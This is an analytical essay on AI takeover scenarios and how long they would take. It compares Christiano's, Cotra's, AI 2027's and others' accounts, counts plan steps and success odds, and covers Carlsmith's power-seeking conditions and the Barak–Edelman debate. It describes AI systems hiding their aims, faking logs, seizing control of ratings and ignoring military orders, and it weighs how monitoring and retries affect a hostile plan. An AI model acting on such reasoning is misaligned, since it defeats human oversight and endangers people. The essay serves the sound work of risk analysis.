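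The dates are the weakest part of this version. Large companies would have to accept a new kind of business partner within weeks. In the second year, each automated factory produces five more every day, so their number doubles about every nine hours. That is roughly a thousand times as fast as Binder's estimates for an economy run by machines.

### Systems that behave well until a crisis

The second part of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano argues that training could produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to do well at whatever its developers reward. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest doesn't solve the problem, because seeming honest then becomes the best way to gain influence.

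At first, these systems gain influence by being useful. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice, so officials consult them more often. Occasionally one fails openly. An automated company might steal money, or a police system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. People correct these failures, but if they correct the small ones well, they may never see a medium-sized one serious enough to make them change course.

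The danger comes when society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. A hospital might manage for a week without its scheduling software, but not if the systems that handle its medicines, electricity and payments also stop and every other hospital has the same problem. Once society is that vulnerable, influence-seeking AI systems gain more by preparing for the aftermath of such a failure than by serving existing institutions. They don't have to coordinate their timing, because the same change affects all of them.

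Christiano expects the collapse to begin with a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, and their failures make conditions less like those the other systems were trained on, so more of them go wrong too. Frightened people add to the breakdown. The takeover could also happen without a visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. The leaders could respond strongly, but they would have to rely on the same automated institutions to do so.

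Christiano gives no dates. The collapse might take only days, but the build-up takes at least as long as governments need to automate their police, ministries and armed forces. The systems and any successors have to behave well throughout that time.

### Research that people can no longer follow

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) describes a faster handover that starts inside one company. A fictional developer called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Cotra assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that training based largely on human ratings is enough to produce one, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra does not forecast that all three assumptions will hold, but thinks a takeover is more likely than not if they do.

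In the laboratory, Alex learns to earn high ratings. Usually this means doing good work, but when its raters are mistaken, Alex can score better by telling them what they want to hear. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on problems such as chip design, robotics and AI itself, and they fit decades of innovation into months. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The researchers can no longer judge Alex's individual decisions, so they rate it on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

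Alex may not have a hidden aim during this time. If it only wants high ratings, it can best get them by looking helpful and safe while people are in charge. Once it is strong enough, it can do better by seizing control of the ratings and stopping people from regaining it. If Alex has other goals, it has to hide them, but its behaviour looks the same. Penalising a failed attempt to seize control could make things worse by teaching Alex to wait until nobody can punish it.

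Cotra gives no total length for the scenario and expects real progress to be slower. In Cotra's main forecast, companies keep training their models for many years while people use them, so testing a model is not clearly separate from relying on it.

An AI company could reach this stage before any ministry does, because it can automate its own research without outside permission. When AI systems write nearly all the code and run the experiments, the staff can't check most of it, and the systems could mislead them even about which programs ran. Misaligned systems might then use the company's computers for their own projects or give the next model their own goals. Christiano says in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each one. A company that automates this quickly ends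 up with more systems and less human work on each.

The table sets the three scenarios side by side.

| | Production web | *What failure looks like*, part 2 | *Without specific countermeasures* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial use | Companies try software that advises managers | AI systems offer useful services | Magma trains and tests Alex |
| Reliance | Companies without the software fall behind | Officials seek the systems' advice more often | Copies of Alex do the research |
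| Delegated authority | Automated companies make their own deals | Police, ministries and armies automate | People judge only broad results |
| Loss of human skill | Human workers leave | People can't recover if many systems fail | Researchers can't follow the work |
| Ending | People can't stop companies they depend on | Systems fail together or ignore orders | Alex seizes control |
| Time given | A few years to replace the workers, or about a year in all in the fast version | None | Decades of innovation in months, but no total |
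| What the systems must do | Their jobs, in the slow versions | Hide their aim until a crisis | Look safe until an attempt would succeed |

### Waiting for budgets, elections and retirements

How long a handover takes depends largely on dates that people fix in advance. An AI system could write a budget request in seconds, but many parliaments vote on the budget only once a year. Any law it drafted overnight would still have to go through committees and votes. If a minister opposes the plan, the system has to change the minister's mind or wait for a successor, possibly until the next election.

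Suppose a tax office wants an AI to decide appeals. It waits 8 months for the next budget, spends 10 months choosing and buying a system, and then runs a 12-month trial. Parliament takes 15 months to change the law, starting when the budget passes.

8 + max(10 + 12, 15) = 30 months

If AI cut the time for choosing and buying the system to almost nothing, the total would fall to 23 months. The change of law would then be holding up the handover, and a more capable system would not make parliament meet more often.

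The people who know the work may stay for much longer. Suppose the tax office stops hiring, and its staff are spread evenly over 40-year careers. Each year, 2.5% of the original staff retire. If the office can work without AI as long as 60% of them remain, it keeps that ability for 16 years, provided they stay in practice. If it instead cuts a fifth of its remaining staff every year, it loses the ability in the third year.

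Government calendars slow a handover only while officials keep to them. Governments can pass emergency budgets, waive laws and dismiss staff, so an AI system can gain authority sooner by making these shortcuts attractive. In *AI 2027*, the race with China makes them attractive, and American leaders come to rely on AI within months. Companies have fewer fixed dates to wait for, because a board can replace its managers with software without an election or a new law.

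### Handovers in Utah, Albania and Washington

Utah took such a shortcut in January 2026, when it became the first US state to let an AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws don't allow this, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

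The head of Utah's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members wrote to the state to object. The state replied on April 21 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The programme was still running in July.

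Handing over the decisions has taken longer than waiving the law. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) says that doctors review the AI's first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. In July, six months after the launch, they were still reviewing every refill, though Doctronic, the company that runs the AI, expected to fully automate the process soon. Under a quota like this, a system would gain authority sooner the more it was used. At 10 prescriptions a day, the AI would reach 250 in 25 days, and at 250 a day it would take one day.

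By October 2026, Utah had AI pilots with four companies (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August), and two health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). State officials can waive laws for AI companies that offer promising technology (ABC News), so a new pilot doesn't have to wait for the legislature.

Albania gave an AI a title long before giving it any power. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI called Diella as a minister that would award all public contracts (Reuters, *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption*, 2025). But the decree that approved the cabinet four days later didn't list Diella. The German broadcaster DW found that the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

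Fourteen months after the announcement, Albania had still not handed procurement decisions over to Diella. The government presented a new procurement model on November 17, 2026 (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, for the public broadcaster). Rama said that the country was ready to start building the new electronic system, according to the government's own account (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella would oversee stages such as writing specifications and evaluating bids, but people would still make the decisions. The system takes longer to build than to announce because it has to comply with European Union law and connect to more than 40 public registers.

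Authority can also pass to an AI because the people who would check its work are gone. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that cuts to staff and contractors had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, though with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said at the same event that he or she wanted to keep people in the loop. Rojas was describing a plan, so there is not yet a handover whose duration can be measured. But budget cuts can remove a human check within a year, without anyone voting to give an AI more authority.

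### Whether an institution can dismiss an AI

One objection to all three scenarios is that an institution can dismiss an AI as it would an employee, and this is true of the present cases. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts only 12 months, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026). If the state lets it lapse, doctors can go on renewing prescriptions as they do elsewhere. Albania could drop Diella even more easily, because officials still award the contracts.

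Dismissing an AI system is much harder when nobody else can do its work. Suppose a pensions office handles 10,000 cases a week, nearly all by AI, and its remaining staff can handle 2,000. If the office dismisses the AI, it will need 18 months to train new staff.

(10,000 − 2,000) × 78 = 624,000 unfinished cases

If the enlarged staff could then handle 12,000 cases a week, they would need another six years to clear the backlog. A state could survive that, although it would be very hard on pensioners. Running an electricity grid at a fifth of its capacity for 18 months would do far more damage.

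A single AI model may also fill thousands of posts, while an employee fills only one, so removing the model would empty all of them on the same day. The institution could replace it with a rival company's model, which is probably the best solution as long as that model doesn't have the same faults. But in Christiano's scenario, many different systems seek influence, so the replacement might too. In the production web, the replacement would face the same pressure to put production first.

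A government that wanted to dismiss the 100 billion AI workers Christiano imagined on AXRP would also need human police, soldiers and engineers to enforce the order.

### How to tell when control has gone

An institution that has handed authority to AI systems finds out whether it can take that authority back only when it tries. In Christiano's scenario, military leaders discover the problem only when the automated forces ignore an order. Watching the AI may not give earlier warning, since a system waiting for a chance to take over also behaves well. Cotra expects people to disagree for years about evidence from the AI's behavior. By the time the evidence is clear, a takeover attempt might be months away or might already have happened.

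Managers can test whether their institution could still safely remove an AI system by comparing how long it could manage without the system with how long people would need to take over the work. If a hospital can manage for three days without its automated pharmacy, and its staff can start dispensing by hand within one day, it can still remove the system. If the staff would need three months, it can't do so safely, even if its contract allows it. Managers also need to check whether the switch to human work relies on the systems they want to remove, for example to send messages or pay staff.

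The most convincing test is to switch the AI off for a while and have people do the work. The institution would have to repeat this drill regularly, since a success five years ago is weak evidence if half the trained staff have since left. A system seeking influence might not resist the drill, because it would expect to be switched back on. The drill therefore shows whether people can do the work, but not whether the AI would let them take it back for good.

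Failing the test doesn't prove that the point of no return has passed, because people might still choose to accept the harm. A country could shut down its automated power grid and go without power for months while engineers rebuilt it. Critch's civil war is a borderline case. If people could win it, then strictly speaking they have not yet lost control, even if they are unwilling to fight. Leaders may stop considering such steps long before they become impossible.

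The police and the armed forces are the most important of these institutions. As long as people staff them, a government can force a company to switch off its AI, even if the losses are large. If the government can no longer count on the police and the armed forces to carry out its orders, it may be unable to take back authority from any other institution.

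## How many steps there are and how far ahead the system must look

The scenarios so far have between three and seven steps each, counting only changes that must be complete before the next can begin. Yudkowsky's and Clymer's scenarios both have five steps, but Yudkowsky's takes about a week and Clymer's about five years. The number of steps mainly affects the chance of success, because the plan can fail at every step.

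### Counting the steps

The table gives the number of steps in the longest chain in each scenario. The count starts with the first hostile step, or with the first handover of decisions if no system is hostile yet. Changes that happen in parallel count as one step. Waiting and deciding don't count, because they change nothing outside the system. None of the scenarios comes with a count, so the totals were made for this comparison, and another reader could reasonably add or drop a step.

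| Scenario | Steps in order | Total | Steps to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without specific countermeasures* | Copies of Alex do the research; people can no longer check it; Alex seizes control | 3 | 3 |
| Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plan | Design; delivery of parts; first machine; nanotechnology; its use against people | 5 | 4 |
| Clymer | Control of OpenEye's data centres; weapon and false intelligence ready; war; attack; industry that runs without people | 5 | 1 according to the narrator, arguably 4 |
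| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Officials rely on AI; police and armies automate; society can't recover from a mass failure; a shock; systems fail together | 5 | 5 |
| Production web, slow version | Software directs staff; automated companies form a closed network; human workers leave; people depend on the companies; resources run out | 5 | 4 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 made loyal to Agent-4; company puts it to work; officials rely on it; first robot factories; industry that runs without people; killing | 6 | 3 |
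| Sable | Copies outside the company; money and helpers; pandemic; survivors hand over machinery; greater intelligence; technology that replaces people; extinction | 7 | Not clear |

Published counts are rare and measure something other than hostile steps. For example, Bostrom's outline has four phases, but the first two come before any hostile step. The counting rule gives no total for *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the economy, the state and culture all change at once.

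The rule also leaves out events that must not happen if the takeover is to succeed. In *AI 2027*, the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4 changes nothing, so it isn't a step, but the takeover might have ended there if two members had voted the other way.

A coarser rule would reduce Clymer's scenario to two steps, an attack and a recovery. A finer rule might count each of the thirty or so successive experiments in U3's weapons research as a separate step, which would turn one of the five steps into about thirty and bring the total to about 34.

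### Multiplying the chances

If each of n steps succeeds with chance q, and one failure ends the plan, the whole plan succeeds with chance qⁿ, so long plans need very reliable steps.

20 steps at 95%: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

100 steps at 99%: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Dividing a scenario into more steps can't make it less likely. Smaller steps are usually easier, so they should be given a higher chance of success. If every step were kept at 95%, Clymer's scenario would have a 90% chance of success when divided into two steps, 77% with five and 17% with 34. If the research as a whole has a 95% chance of success, each of its thirty experiments must have a chance of about 99.8%.

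0.95^(1/30) ≈ 0.998

A count of steps is therefore useful only if we also know how likely a step of that size is to succeed. Nobody has measured this for takeover plans, but researchers have measured how often AI systems complete ordinary tasks of different lengths.

### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them, rather than by counting steps. He used METR's tests of AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. METR summarises each agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Ord found that a simple rule fit the results about as well as METR's own curve: the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying.

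If L is the length of the task and H is the 50% time horizon, then:

chance of success = 2^(−L/H)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. The number of steps makes no difference if the total length is the same, because six ten-minute tasks are as hard to complete as one sixty-minute task.

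Setting the chance of success to 90% shows how much longer than the task the horizon has to be.

H ÷ L = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

For a 99% chance of success, H has to be about 69 times L. An agent that completes week-long tasks half the time would therefore need an H of about 69 weeks to complete them 99% of the time.

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported METR's estimate of H for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. H measures how long a human expert would work on set software tasks, not how long an AI can run or plan. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the tests contained few very long tasks. Newer models are more capable, and in November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI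 R&D were also getting harder to measure.

Suppose a plan needed 2,000 hours of human work, about one person's working year. A 90% chance of success would require a horizon of 13,200 hours, or 1,100 times 12 hours. That increase is about ten doublings, which would take a little over five years at the average pace of 2019 to 2025 and less at a faster pace.

This is not a forecast of when a takeover becomes possible. METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Also, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes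 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Whether the chance of failure stays the same

Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton added a second number, k, which describes how the rate changes during a task.

chance of success = 2^(−(L/H)^k)

When k = 1 this is the half-life model, and when k is below 1 the failure rate falls over time. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

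| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of H | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| H | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times H | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times H | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The revision raises an AI's estimated chance of completing very long tasks, but it makes high reliability harder to reach. For a 90% chance of success, the AI's 50% horizon must now be 23 times as long as the task, instead of 6.6 times. Under the curve that METR (2026) uses, it must be about nine times as long for a model whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right for very reliable performance. This matters because a cautious system would want much better odds than 50% before attempting a takeover.

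A falling failure rate might mean that agents get through the hardest part of a task early, or that they learn as they go. It might also result only from averaging easy and hard tasks together. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 30% in the first hour. After three hours, most of the surviving attempts are on the easy tasks, so the average has dropped to about 16%, although the rate for each task hasn't changed.

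Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can't distinguish these explanations. A curve that seems to show a falling failure rate is compatible with a constant or even rising rate within each task. Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as the same work done alone. In four experiments with two open AI models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to read.

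If larger systems behave the same way, q falls as n rises, and multiplying success rates from short tasks would overestimate the chance of completing a long plan. Zhao's tasks were artificial and the models were far weaker than a system that could attempt a takeover, but the results are still a reason not to assume that an AI that does each part well can complete the whole plan.

### Retries, repairs and other routes

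All these formulas treat a failure as final, which, taken literally, would make the big scenarios impossible. In *AI 2027*, for example, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at fifty times human speed would do 3.75 million years' worth of human work in three months. If any one mistake in that work ended the plan, the plan would have no chance. In practice, most of the work happens in parallel, and most mistakes only delay the plan until they are corrected.

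A plan of twenty steps, each with an 80% chance of working, has about a 1% chance of success if every step must work the first time. Being able to retry failed steps greatly improves those odds.

one try per step: 0.80²⁰ ≈ 1%

two tries: 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44%

three tries: 0.992²⁰ ≈ 85%

The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first and that a failure does no lasting harm. But a hostile system's failure may reveal its plan. If one in four failures did, the twenty-step plan would have only about a 30% chance of success, even with unlimited tries. Good monitoring can therefore make a long plan unattractive without preventing any single step.

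Repair is similar, except that the system corrects a step after moving on. Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant failure rate would indicate that AI agents are bad at repair. People seem to be better at it. In METR's data, they completed 1.5-hour tasks about half the time and 12-hour tasks more than a fifth of the time, whereas a constant failure rate would give 0.4% for the longer tasks. But the human results combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern without repairs.

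A system can also switch to another plan. If it had five independent plans, each with a 36% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 89%.

1 − 0.64⁵ ≈ 89%

Real plans are rarely independent. If all five require the system to stay undiscovered during the same first month, and it has a 50% chance of that, its overall chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many plans it has. Trying one plan may also ruin the others. U3, for example, could hardly go back to winning officials' trust after a failed biological attack.

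### The dispute over multiplying stages

Critics of AI risk sometimes multiply chances to argue that a takeover is unlikely. If a takeover needs ten things to happen and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 0.1%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%.

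0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Yudkowsky finds three faults in such calculations. People forget to estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded. A candidate who has passed four stages, for example, is evidently stronger than he looked at the start. People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, even for stages that are nearly certain, and they leave out ways to reach the same result without passing through every stage.

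All three faults can affect estimates of a takeover. An AI that has already deceived its developers and gained a government's trust is probably very capable, so it should be more likely to succeed at the next step than it was at the first. Suppose a critic gives each of the six steps in *AI 2027* a 60% chance, which makes the chance of completing all six about 5%. If success at the first two steps showed that the system was exceptionally capable, and the chance for each of the other four should therefore be 90%, the chance of completing all six would be about 24%.

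Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is a more careful case. It broke the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, from whether companies could build the dangerous kind of system to whether its takeover would be a catastrophe. Multiplying their probabilities gave about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Soares objected to both the method and the figures.

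In 2022 Soares argued that disaster can happen by any of several routes, so blocking one leaves the others open, while a good outcome needs many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, the organisation that builds the system has to use the solution, and the rest of the world has to give that organisation enough time. On this view, critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps to disaster should instead multiply the probabilities of the conditions for a good outcome.

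Soares's argument can go wrong in the same way as the one it opposes. If a good outcome has three requirements, each with a 60% chance, multiplying gives it only a 22% chance, but a world competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others. Listing many routes to disaster has a similar weakness if they all depend on one assumption, such as an AI that wants power and can hide it. Multiplying is still the right way to judge a single plan if each step's chance is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The total risk of a takeover must also include the risk from other plans.

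### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

A plan also needs a system motivated to carry it out. Carlsmith set out three groups of conditions for this in 2025, building on a 2024 framework.

- **Agency:** the system can make plans, and those plans actually drive its behaviour. It keeps to a plan long enough to carry it out, and its search for plans includes ones that involve seizing power.
- **Motivation:** the system cares at least partly about what happens in the world as a result of its actions. It cares about outcomes far enough ahead for the attempt to succeed and for the power to be of use afterwards.
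- **Incentives:** given everything it wants and all its options, seizing power looks better to the system than its best peaceful alternative.

The condition about time concerns how far into the future the AI cares about outcomes, not how far ahead it can plan. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has ten minutes to finish a piece of code. Extra computing power might help, but if stealing it takes an hour, the theft is pointless no matter how far ahead the AI can plan.

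Carlsmith considers this condition less certain than the others. Companies want systems that plan well and get results, so they are likely to create most of the other conditions on purpose. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build AI that cares about the unlimited future, and many useful tasks are short. In 2024 he called this a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that an AI would care about the whole future of the universe.

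However, an AI's goals can extend further into the future than its makers intend. An AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future. Even a task with a deadline can require looking past it. One reader of the 2024 version said that a good assistant asked for coffee within five minutes should notice if a much better coffee would be ready one second later.

The number of steps matters again in the incentive condition. Suppose a system values peaceful work at 50 and a successful takeover at 100, minus 10 because it dislikes the lying involved. A failed attempt is worth 0. The system should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success, p, is high enough.

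p × (100 − 10) > 50, so p > 56%

If each step has a 95% chance of success, a five-step plan has a 77% chance of working and passes this test, while a twenty-step plan has a 36% chance and fails it. A stronger dislike of lying, or a better peaceful alternative, would raise the threshold. Carlsmith argues that the classic arguments could leave out such details because they imagined a system so powerful that almost any plan would work. Such a system faces little risk of failure, and with many routes open it can choose one that breaks none of its own rules.

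### One week, three years and thirty years

The same condition requires very different things of fast and slow takeovers. In the table's thirty-year plan, which is invented, a single system slowly gains control by waiting for officials to retire and for friendlier governments to win elections.

| | One week | Three years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plan | *AI 2027*, race ending | Invented plan |
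| How far ahead the system must care | A little over a week | A few months to gain and use control, about three years to do without people | More than thirty years |
| How far ahead it must plan | Most of the week, since there is no time to correct a bad design | One stage at a time may be enough | One stage at a time, unless early steps pay off only decades later |
| An ordinary task with a long enough goal | Run a month-long advertising campaign | Help a company grow over five years | Manage a young worker's retirement savings |

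An AI would need to look only a short way ahead to benefit from a fast takeover. If a takeover took one week, an AI with a month-long task would have three weeks left to use its power, while an AI with a week-long task would gain nothing, because its task would end just as it gained power. A takeover this fast would require extraordinary ability, but if it were possible, giving AI systems only short-term goals would be a weak safeguard.

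A system can carry out a three-year plan without planning every step in advance. In September 2027, Agent-4 only needs to make Agent-5 loyal, and Agent-5 can work out the rest, including where to build the robot factories. But this works only if Agent-4 cares about what happens after it is replaced. A system that cares only about this month's ratings has no reason to prepare its successor, even if it can foresee everything the successor would do.

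If a takeover would take thirty years, the main obstacle becomes how far ahead the system cares about outcomes. For a system that discounts outcomes by 10% per year of delay, an outcome three years away keeps 73% of its value, while one thirty years away keeps only 4%. Some tasks, such as managing retirement savings, do involve a thirty-year goal, but such a goal is useless to a hostile system if its developers replace it after a year or two with one that has different goals. An unplanned loss of control can take just as long without any system caring that far ahead or having its goals carried on by its successors.

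### Barak and Edelman on long-range planning

In 2022, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman questioned whether a hostile AI could plan better than people over the long term. They argued that it would face people aided by AI systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, winning a chess game or writing a program to order. The hostile AI would therefore need an advantage in setting strategy over years, which those systems don't do.

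Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would have much of an advantage over people in long-term planning. A powerful computer improves a weather forecast for next week, but for a day three months away even the best model can do little better than the seasonal average. They expect business and politics to be similar, with events beyond some point so unpredictable that a simple rule of thumb works as well as a sophisticated calculation. In their view, an AI engineer would be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive would be only slightly better than a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

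They cite test scores from the Swedish army, in which chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in some professions where decisions are shorter-term. This is weak evidence, because companies choose their leaders for many qualities besides reasoning ability, and we can't infer from differences among people what a much more capable mind could do.

They also expected training to favour short-term goals. If an AI gets its reward only after a long series of actions, its chance of reaching the reward is qⁿ, just like the chance that a long plan succeeds. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI reaches the reward 37% of the time after 100 actions but only 0.004% of the time after 1,000, so the developers would have almost nothing to train on.

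Training on short tasks need not produce a long-term goal, either. Barak and Edelman give the example of GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word. It could have raised its average score over a long text by repeating one word endlessly, because the next word is easy to predict after about ten repetitions. It didn't, since training had rewarded each prediction separately rather than the total.

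Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that wealth and technology can keep growing, whereas weather varies within fixed limits, so a good early economic decision may matter more as time passes. A planner can also start from slow, predictable trends and fill in the details later. Another reader argued that an AI with no advantage at long plans would choose short ones, where its engineering skill counted most. If the one-week scenario is possible, Barak and Edelman's argument offers little reassurance about it. The argument applies much better to plans in which the AI must outmanoeuvre governments for years.

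Long-range AI might not need a large advantage to spread. One reader suggested that its advantage might be equivalent to only a 50% increase in computing power. In a competitive market, that could be enough for nearly everyone to adopt it, unless companies and governments agreed that the extra risk wasn't worthwhile.

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Leading companies now use it to train agents that do a day's work or more, which weakens part of their argument. Their main claim about strategy remains untested, because it concerns plans that span years, still much longer than a day.

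### Christiano's replies

Christiano's main objection was that long-term goals could appear even if nobody needed long-range planning. He described two ways this could happen.

One scenario begins with an AI that writes software for a business. The owner rewards it for code that works well, but it also earns rewards by hiding faults, altering logs or faking user reports. Weeks later the owner discovers the tampering and adds it to the training data as an example of what not to do. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to care whether people will *ever* discover what it did, and so tamper only where nobody will find out.

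Suppose 95 of 100 AI systems care only about the current task and 5 care about the distant future. The 95 tamper whenever it helps them on the current task, and they eventually get caught. The 5 behave well because they have more to lose. If training removes every system caught tampering, only the 5 remain. Christiano guessed there was about a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if companies kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

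The other way is deceptive alignment. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, because a good score protects the goal from change. Very few short-term goals lead to equally good scores, apart from the goal of scoring well itself. Training might therefore arrive at a long-term goal because there are so many of them. Christiano noted that this could happen even if the AI was worse than people at long-range reasoning, since it only has to understand that it should behave well for now. He gave about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

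Barak and Edelman argue that AI would gain little from *planning* far ahead, while Christiano argues that it may come to *care* about the distant future anyway. Both could be right, in which case a system would have a reason to take over but no special talent for long campaigns. It would then do best to behave well and wait for an opportunity that needed only a few steps.

Edelman answered that businesses wouldn't ignore tampering, because an AI that falsifies its results hurts its employer first, much as a dishonest accountant does. Another participant replied that training could stop the visible cheating without making the AI honest, and that a business would have little reason to look further once the problem seemed gone.

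Edelman also thought that deception would refute the original argument only if it appeared extremely consistently. If only some powerful systems developed hidden long-term goals, people could use the others against them. Christiano agreed that this would be much better. But people would still have to know which systems were deceptive, and he doubted that they could reliably tell those from systems that merely want a high score.
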